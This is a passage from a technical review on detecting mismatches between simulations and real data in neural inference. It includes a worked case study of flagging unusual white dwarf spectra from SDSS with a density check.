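Using the training simulations, they train a second network to predict $\mu(s)$, the average of certain bounded functions of a single measurement, given the summary. The functions are random Fourier features $\phi$, the random cosines described earlier. For $N$ real measurements $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they then search for

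$$s^* = \arg\min_s \left\lVert \mu(s) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

and give $s^*$ to the original network. This approximately minimises the MMD between the real measurements and those that the summary implies.

An outlier has little influence because a cosine never exceeds one, however extreme the measurement. If 20 of 100 measurements are 8 standard deviations too high, the mean of all 100 rises by 1.6 standard deviations. With a Gaussian model and a kernel one standard deviation wide, the mean that minimises the MMD shifts by less than 0.001 standard deviations, apart from sampling noise.

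The method improved estimates of a molecule's shape from noisy microscope images when some of the images contained only noise. In an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting, it did better than the unadjusted network but worse than a network trained with simulated measurement errors. It can fail when outliers are very common. If a calibration error shifts every measurement by the same amount, the shifted data may match another valid summary perfectly, in which case the method would not correct the error.

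Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, address a data set in which some of the summary statistics are wrong. They first give more weight to simulations whose statistics resemble the observed ones, then train the network on the weighted set. This step, called preconditioning, keeps simulations with extremely large values from dominating the training.

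They then assume that each observed statistic equals a simulated one plus an error that is usually tiny but occasionally large. Under this assumption, they sample plausible corrected statistics and average the network's outputs over them.

In one test, the model produced only positive values, but 5% of the real values came from a distribution centred at −1. The model therefore could not produce the smallest value in the data, but the mean and variance were still usable, and the target was the parameter that best matched them. The table shows results over 100 data sets, with ranges for two ways of choosing the weights.

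| Method | Average error | Share of 95% intervals that contain the target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.01 | 0% |
| Error model only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Preconditioning only | 0.40–0.46 | 17–19% |
| Both | 0.07–0.09 | 85–98% |

Both parts were necessary in this test. One version of the combined method fitted the real growth curves of three out of four tumours better than any competing method, and tied for the best fit on the fourth.

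The estimated errors also help with diagnosis by showing which statistics conflict with the simulator. For the dusty star, however, they would show only that colour and lines disagree, not which is wrong. Kelly and colleagues note that preconditioning alone can't help where the simulator produces no similar data. Their method also trains a network for each observation, with 20,000 simulations per data set in the tests, so it suits a few important flagged inputs better than thousands of routine ones.

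### Extending the simulator

When many flags have the same cause, extending the simulator is usually the best long-term response. This can mean simulating a missing class, improving the noise model, or widening a parameter range that is too narrow. The widened range should extend somewhat beyond the values expected in the real data.

Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Don't Cut Corners*, found that networks trained on parameters drawn evenly from a box give poor answers near its edges. They propose drawing some parameters from tails outside the box. During training, each simulation is weighted by the prior density of its parameters divided by the density from which they were drawn, so the network still learns the posterior for the intended prior.

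They tested this on four cosmological parameters with 3,000 simulations. They scored the network by the error rate of a classifier used to distinguish its samples from MCMC samples, with 0.5 the best possible score. For a test case near the edge of the box, Gaussian tails raised the score from 0.307 to 0.458. In a simpler problem, neither increasing the number of simulations from 500 to 10,000 nor making the network eight times as wide helped much.

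The tails use up simulations quickly when there are many parameters. If the box has width $W$ and the tails have scale $\sigma$, the share of simulations inside the box is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{W}\right)^{-d}$$

for $d$ parameters. With $\sigma = 0.1W$, this is 64% for two parameters, 41% for four, 17% for eight and 7% for twelve. The advantage persisted with four parameters, but with eight the network did worse than the standard one well inside the box, and with twelve the advantage was gone.

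The method makes most sense if parameters outside the box are possible. Tirapongprasert and Ho also report a small gain when the prior is zero outside the box, and attribute it to the extra simulations there. But by their formula, those simulations have zero weight in training, so this explanation is doubtful.

After extending the simulations, the user has to retrain the model, rebuild the density estimate and reset the threshold. A fair test is to design the extension using half of the flagged inputs and see whether the other half now pass. Passing shows only that the new simulations resemble the data, so the accuracy of the model's answers needs a separate check.

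### Recording and reporting flags

| What to record for each flag | Why |
|---|---|
| Score, p-value and threshold | Others can apply a stricter or looser cut |
| Versions of the simulations, features and density estimate | A rebuilt detector produces different flags |
| Noise level, date and instrument | These help to find common causes |
| The model's original answer and error bar, even if withheld | Others can measure how exclusion changes the results |
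| Suspected cause and the evidence for it | Later flags with the same cause take less work |
| Response, final answer and method used | Readers can tell corrected answers from original ones |

A report should give the number of flagged inputs, the total number of inputs, and the share of held-out simulations flagged at the same threshold. For the human decision data, it could state that the test flagged 1,502 of 15,000 data sets (10.0%) at a threshold meant to flag 5% of simulations. Slower methods produced accepted answers for 1,381 of the flagged data sets, and the other 121 remained unresolved.

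If the study reports an average or a trend, it should give the result with and without the flagged inputs. The study should also break down the flagged share by properties measured independently of the model, such as brightness or shape. In the galaxy example, the detector flagged 33% of the galaxies overall, but the share was 15% for round galaxies and 60% for disks.

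## A full example: white dwarf spectra

A white dwarf is the small, dense remnant most stars leave when they run out of nuclear fuel. Astronomers sort white dwarfs by the chemical elements that absorb light in their spectra. Vincent, Bergeron and Dufour (2025), in *Synthetic Spectroscopy for White Dwarf Classification*, trained classifiers for this task entirely on synthetic spectra and applied them to real ones from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). They then used a KDE to flag real spectra unlike the synthetic ones.

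Training on simulated spectra made sense because most types of white dwarf are rare. About 80% of known white dwarfs have pure hydrogen atmospheres, 7% have pure helium and 8% have featureless spectra, which leaves 5% for all other types. Fewer than 200 known spectra contain lines of ionised helium, while the synthetic training set has 43,379 such spectra.

### Making the training spectra

The simulator is a set of model atmospheres, which give the spectrum of a white dwarf for a chosen temperature, surface gravity and composition. Vincent and colleagues interpolated between these models to make 280,000 spectra, and added 10,000 flat lines to represent featureless stars. To make the spectra resemble SDSS data, they then did the following:

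1. Blur each spectrum to the resolution of the SDSS instrument and resample it between 3,842 and 7,000 Å.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, for a signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) between 9 and 50. The S/N is the light level divided by the typical random error, so at 10 the noise is about a tenth of the light.
3. Shift the spectrum by a random velocity of up to 100 km/s and slightly distort its overall shape.
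4. Divide by a smoothed running median about 135 Å wide, which brings the light level between the lines close to 1. Real spectra get the same treatment.

Step 4 already limits what the density check can detect. It protects the classifiers from errors in overall brightness and colour, but it also removes most of the broad red slope that a cool companion star adds to a spectrum.

The noise in step 2 has the same strength at all wavelengths, but the strength of real SDSS noise varies with wavelength. Vincent and colleagues found that this mismatch is more common at low S/N.

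Noise also complicates the labels, because the spectrum of a model atmosphere that contains hydrogen may have no visible hydrogen line after step 2. They therefore labelled a set of clear cases and used an algorithm to extend those labels to similar spectra. They estimate that about 7% of the training data still have wrong labels, mostly in mixtures of hydrogen and helium.

### Six classifiers and their accuracy

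Each of the six classifiers is built from decision trees and detects one signature: hydrogen, neutral helium, ionised helium, carbon, calcium or the absence of features. Their probabilities don't have to sum to one, so all six can be low for the same spectrum. Of the 6,924 spectra with S/N above 20, 78 received no label, and 45 of those were white dwarfs with an ordinary companion star. Only two were magnetic white dwarfs with hydrogen lines, so low probabilities would not have helped much in finding that class.

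The table compares the classifiers with human labels, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Signature | F1, S/N above 20 | F1, S/N 10–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 99% | Similar |
| Neutral helium | 96% | Similar |
| Carbon | 80% | Similar |
| Ionised helium | 80% | 39% |
| Calcium | 72% | 61% |
| No features | 80% | 26% |

Some of the disagreements came from human mistakes. At high S/N, for example, 150 of the 178 disputed calcium detections were real. After Vincent and colleagues corrected the labels, all six scores at high S/N were above 90%, excluding a type of hot carbon star that was missing from the training set.

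At S/N 10–20, the corrected scores were also above 90%, except for featureless spectra, which scored 35%. This result is less certain because the researchers inspected at most 100 disagreements of each kind per signature and assumed that most of the rest followed the same pattern.

Every classifier failed to label 401 of the spectra that humans had called featureless. This failure is informative because a featureless spectrum contains only noise. Vincent and colleagues suggest that faint signals or an inaccurate noise model could be responsible.

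### Settings of the density check

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Features | 150 principal components, fitted on synthetic spectra |
| Density estimate | KDE with Gaussian kernels and ordinary distance |
| Bandwidth | Scott's rule in scikit-learn |
| Threshold, S/N above 20 | One standard deviation from a curve fitted to the real scores |
| Threshold, S/N of 20 or less | Two standard deviations from the same curve |

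The principal components probably preserve emission lines well, even though the synthetic spectra contain absorption lines but no emission lines. Hydrogen emits and absorbs at the same wavelengths, so an emission line moves a spectrum along the same components as an absorption line, but in the opposite direction, where there are no synthetic spectra.

The detector may not need all 150 components. Independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, so once the first components have captured the real differences between spectra, the rest mostly describe noise. Vincent and colleagues don't report how the detector performs with fewer.

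### Do the plotted scores fit Scott's rule?

For 100,000 to 290,000 training spectra, Scott's rule in scikit-learn gives a bandwidth of 0.92 to 0.93, and the highest possible score is about −126, as in the earlier calculation for 150 features. Vincent and colleagues plot the scores of the real spectra against S/N and show any score below −225 as −225. The scores of ordinary spectra rise roughly exponentially up to an S/N of 30 and then level off. Many spectra with an S/N below 30 lie at the bottom of the plot.

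Vincent and colleagues take the low scores at low S/N as support for the idea that their noise model is wrong there. But scores would fall somewhat even with a perfect noise model, because noisy spectra lie further apart. The size of that drop depends on whether they rescaled the components to equal spread before the KDE, which they don't mention doing.

To estimate the difference roughly, suppose all 150 components contain only noise, the synthetic spectra cover S/N values from 9 to 50 evenly, and the real noise follows the simulation exactly.

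| S/N | Drop from the score at S/N 50, original components | Drop, rescaled components |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 325 |

With the original components, correct noise barely affects the score, so a decline of more than a few units would point to a gap between simulated and real spectra. But if the components were rescaled, correct noise alone would produce a steep curve that flattens at high S/N, much like the one in the plot.

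The plotted range fits the original components better than rescaled ones. With rescaling, an ordinary spectrum would score about −155 at an S/N of 50 but about −480 at an S/N of 10, far below the lowest plotted value. With the original components, ordinary spectra could score between −126 and −225. The plotted range is not conclusive evidence, and scoring held-out synthetic spectra at each S/N would be a much better test. If their scores fall as fast as those of the real spectra, the noise model is not the cause.

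If the components were not rescaled, the kernels are also very wide. The bandwidth of 0.92 is then almost as large as the light level between the lines, and at least eight times the noise in each component. A change $\delta$ in the spectrum lowers the score by roughly $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/(2h^2)$ if the components capture it. An emission line that adds twice the normal light level over 20 pixels lowers the score by about 47. A line that changes the light by 30% over the same 20 pixels lowers it by only about 1 and would be easy to miss.

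### A threshold fitted to real spectra

Vincent and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the real spectra's scores as a function of S/N and measured each score's residual from the fit. They flagged spectra with residuals of more than one standard deviation if the S/N was above 20, and more than two if it was 20 or below.

Letting the threshold depend on S/N was sensible, because a single cut would have flagged mostly noisy spectra. But the threshold curve comes from real data, so it flags spectra that are unusual for their noise level and can miss others that differ from the simulations. If the simulated noise is wrong for nearly all spectra at an S/N of 12, the curve is lower there and most of those spectra pass.

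The standard deviation is also a fragile choice. If the residuals followed a Gaussian, the low side alone would contain about 1,100 flagged spectra above an S/N of 20 and about 160 below it, but the actual total was 294. A few extremely low scores probably made the standard deviation much larger than the ordinary scatter.

Suppose 990 ordinary spectra have residuals with a standard deviation of 5, and ten damaged ones lie 1,000 below the curve. The standard deviation of all 1,000 residuals is then about 100. A spectrum 50 below the curve passes, even though its residual is ten times the ordinary standard deviation. A measure that resists outliers, such as 1.48 times the median absolute residual, would stay near 5.

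### What the detector flagged

The detector flagged 294 of 13,763 spectra, or 2.1%. To measure recall, Vincent and colleagues used cataclysmic variables and magnetic white dwarfs, both of which were certainly missing from the training set. Cataclysmic variables are pairs of stars in which a white dwarf pulls gas from its companion, and the gas often produces strong emission lines. Magnetic white dwarfs have fields that split their absorption lines into several parts.

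| Type | Spectra | Flagged | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataclysmic variables | 100 | 92 | 92% | 85–96% |
| Magnetic white dwarfs | 136 | 49 | 36% | 28–44% |
| Both | 236 | 141 | 60% | – |

The detector clearly works better than chance, since randomly flagging 2.1% of the spectra would find about two cataclysmic variables and three magnetic white dwarfs. But the overall recall of 60% depends mainly on how many of each type were in the test. *The DESI Data Release 1 white dwarf catalogue* (Swan, Gänsicke and colleagues, 2026) reports 232 cataclysmic variables among the spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). *White Dwarf Classification of DESI DR1 Spectra* (Amorim, Costa Junior and colleagues, 2026) reports 547 magnetic white dwarfs in the same data release. With that mix and the same recall for each type, overall recall would be 53%.

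The difference between the types makes physical sense, because emission lines have no counterpart in the synthetic spectra, while a weakly split hydrogen line still looks much like an ordinary one. *A Comprehensive Study of the Magnetic White Dwarfs in DESI DR1* (2026) notes that fields below about 1 million gauss split the lines too little to detect in medium-resolution spectra. Even classifiers trained on magnetic white dwarfs struggle to identify them. The one in *Classifying white dwarfs from multi-object spectroscopy surveys with machine learning* (Munday, Tremblay and colleagues, 2026) identified 61% of magnetic white dwarfs with hydrogen lines and mistook many of the others for ordinary hydrogen white dwarfs.

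The true recall for magnetic white dwarfs may be below 36%. Munday and colleagues found many such stars in DESI data that earlier catalogues list as nonmagnetic, partly because DESI has better resolution. If the SDSS labels also omit stars with weak fields, the test contained too few of the difficult cases.

A missed flag often leaves the chemical label correct, because a magnetic star with hydrogen lines does contain hydrogen. Among the mistakes at S/N above 20, Vincent and colleagues describe only 15 that involve magnetic stars in the hydrogen, helium and featureless labels. But for someone who needs a sample of nonmagnetic stars, missing 87 of 136 is a serious failure.

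### The other 153 flags

Vincent and colleagues inspected the 153 flagged spectra that belonged to neither type and judged all of them to be real outliers. Some showed light from a companion star or heavy pollution by metals. Others had large data-processing errors, or noise that increased sharply towards one end of the spectrum.

If they are right, the detector raised no false flags. But they defined outliers to include any spectrum whose noise differs significantly from the simulations, which leaves a lot of room for judgement at low S/N. They also don't report inspecting any unflagged spectra for comparison. A stricter test would mix the 153 flagged spectra with 153 unflagged ones of similar S/N and ask experts to judge them without knowing which had been flagged.

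Inspecting unflagged spectra would also give some idea of recall for the other kinds of outlier. The most obvious gap is white dwarfs with companion stars, which the study lists among the main expected outliers without reporting recall for them.

The public catalogue keeps the flagged spectra and marks their type with an asterisk, as in "\*DA" for a flagged star with hydrogen lines. It also lists every score, so users can set their own threshold. Vincent and colleagues advise users who need a pure sample to discard flagged spectra with an S/N below 20, because noise in these spectra may look like spectral lines. At high S/N, they suggest checking the spectra with the lowest scores for unusual stars.

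They don't report how often the labels of flagged spectra are wrong. They could use the labels they corrected by hand to measure this at each noise level.

### Later work on unusual white dwarfs

No later study seems to have repeated the density check. Munday and colleagues point out that the synthetic spectra are private, which makes a direct comparison difficult. They trained their own network on real DESI spectra instead, but their training set had only 12 cataclysmic variables. When a star's type was missing from the training data, the network tended to label it a hydrogen star if its spectrum showed any hydrogen absorption.

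Munday and colleagues looked for rare types using UMAP, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar spectra close together. Most cataclysmic variables formed their own group. Magnetic stars with clearly split hydrogen lines lay to the side of the ordinary hydrogen stars, but those with stronger fields were scattered. Unlike a low density score, such a map can show what an unusual group has in common, but a person still has to interpret the groups.

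López-Sanjuan, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *J-PLUS*, took a different approach to 14,844 white dwarfs observed through 12 colour filters. They fitted model atmospheres to each star and calculated

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{12} \frac{(f_j - f_j^{\text{best}})^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $f_j$ is the brightness in filter $j$, $f_j^{\text{best}}$ the value from the best-fitting model and $\sigma_j$ the measurement error. They flagged stars above 23.2, a value that only 1% should exceed if the models and errors are right.

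That gave 771 flags where they expected 148, so the excess measures how often the real stars depart from the models or the stated errors. The SDSS threshold has no expected count to compare against. Dividing by each star's errors also accounts for differences in noise, as long as the errors are accurate.

López-Sanjuan and colleagues then made a UMAP of the differences between each star and its best-fitting model. It separated 98 stars polluted by metals, and 282 that were mostly blends of two objects, from 391 whose differences showed no clear pattern. The scatter in that last group was nearly twice as large as expected, perhaps because some measurement errors were underestimated.

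### Repeating the test

A repeat could use SDSS again or move to DESI, where Swan and colleagues classified 44,409 white dwarfs by eye. Moving to DESI would require new synthetic spectra that match its resolution and defects. Munday and colleagues found that DESI's measured light is systematically too low between 4,285 and 4,410 Å, a range that includes a hydrogen line. A threshold fitted to real spectra would hide this error because it is constant. Swan and colleagues also warn that DESI's reported S/N can be far too high, with some values of 100 corresponding to about 20. A threshold that depends on S/N would therefore need corrected values.

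| What to vary | Versions to compare | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | $h/4$ to $4h$, with original and rescaled components | Do narrower kernels find more magnetic stars? |
| Number of components | 10, 30, 75, 150 and 300, with and without the length of the remainder | Do the later components contain more than noise? |
| Noise model | Equal noise, noise scaled to each pixel's measured error, and residuals from real spectra | Do the low scores at low S/N disappear? |
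| Threshold | The current rule, a version that resists outliers, and a quantile of held-out simulations in each S/N bin | How many flags mark departures from the simulations themselves? |

The record should also include the software version. *Fixing KernelDensity's handling of data variance in scikit-learn* describes a proposed correction that would scale the bandwidth to the spread of the data, so the same settings could produce a different detector after an update that includes it.

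For a fair comparison of bandwidths, components and noise models, each version should flag the same number of spectra, say 294, with recall reported separately for cataclysmic variables and magnetic stars. Choosing the settings on half of the 236 known outliers and measuring recall on the other half guards against settings that do well only by chance.
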